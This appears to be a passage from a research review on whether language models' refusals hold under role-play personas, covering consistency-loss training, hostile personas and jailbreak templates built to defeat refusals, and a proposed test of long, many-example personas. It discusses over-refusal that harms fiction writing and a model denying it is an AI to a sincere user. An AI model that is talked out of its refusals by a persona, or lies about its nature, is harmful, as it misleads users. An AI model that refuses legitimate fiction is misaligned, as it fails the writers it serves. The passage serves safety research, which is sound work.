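Refusing to give real help with serious harm is the only behaviour that belongs in all three rows of the table, which is a good argument for training chosen behaviours to hold under any persona. The consistency loss fits this division between fixed and variable behaviours fairly well, because it applies only to harmful requests. PerMix-RLVR suits the support assistant best. It suits research on pupils' mistakes less well, because a simulated kindergartener should not reliably find square roots.

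The hard part is telling requests for fiction from requests for help with real acts. A novelist who asks how the captain would threaten a rival wants dialogue, but someone else may use the same words to get help with a real threat. If training makes a model refuse more harmless requests, fiction will probably be among the first uses to suffer, because so much of it involves crime and violence. Models already play villains less convincingly than heroes, and in ANIMASK a ruthless character often backed down when her persona called for force. Training that holds every character to the Assistant's values would make this worse.

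Reflection's rules for Beam sort principles into three tiers. Safety and the model's core identity as an AI assistant are "invariants", which no developer or user message may override. Accuracy and following instructions are commitments the model should always try to keep, though they interact with the instructions it gets. Helpfulness, which includes much of the model's style, is a default that applies unless someone asks for something else.

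Under these rules a customer could presumably rename Beam and give it the persona of a gruff sea captain, as long as it remained an AI assistant. The rules don't specify what should happen inside a story. If another character asks the captain whether he is a machine, "no" is the right line of dialogue, but the same answer is a lie if a user sincerely wants to know. A rule about identity has to distinguish these cases, and a test that only counts how often the model admits to being an AI can't tell them apart.

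A low identity score is hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude Haiku 4.5's low score as Voldemort could reflect welcome caution or a failure to play a role that was legitimate to request. If the model would have refused the same requests in Voldemort's voice, dropping the voice did not make it safer.

### Different personas, but not longer ones

None of the five experiments measured the effect of making a persona longer or richer. Oh and colleagues used test personas of one or two sentences. Zhao and colleagues compared different system prompts, and Pang and colleagues used jailbreak templates and forced openings. Maiya and colleagues told models to drop a character and showed them one earlier reply in another voice. Li and colleagues tested new hostile personas, but they limited the length of the personas used in training.

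The hostile personas are still the most encouraging evidence that defaults can be trained to hold. They were built to defeat refusals, so they are probably harder to resist than a long account of a captain's debts and home port. But a long context can also work by combining many weak pieces of evidence, as the harmless facts about Hitler did, and a model that resists a single forceful paragraph may not resist their combined effect.

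To test this, researchers could give the original and trained versions of one model the same persona, varying the description from one sentence to several pages and the number of sample answers from four to more than a hundred. The persona would have to approve of something the model refuses. The results would show whether training had only strengthened the model's prior against the persona or had also reduced the effect of each additional piece of description or sample answer.

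Developers could also train on long personas from the start. The consistency loss doesn't depend on the persona's length, so the same penalty could apply to a captain described in one sentence, in ten pages, or through a hundred of his own replies.
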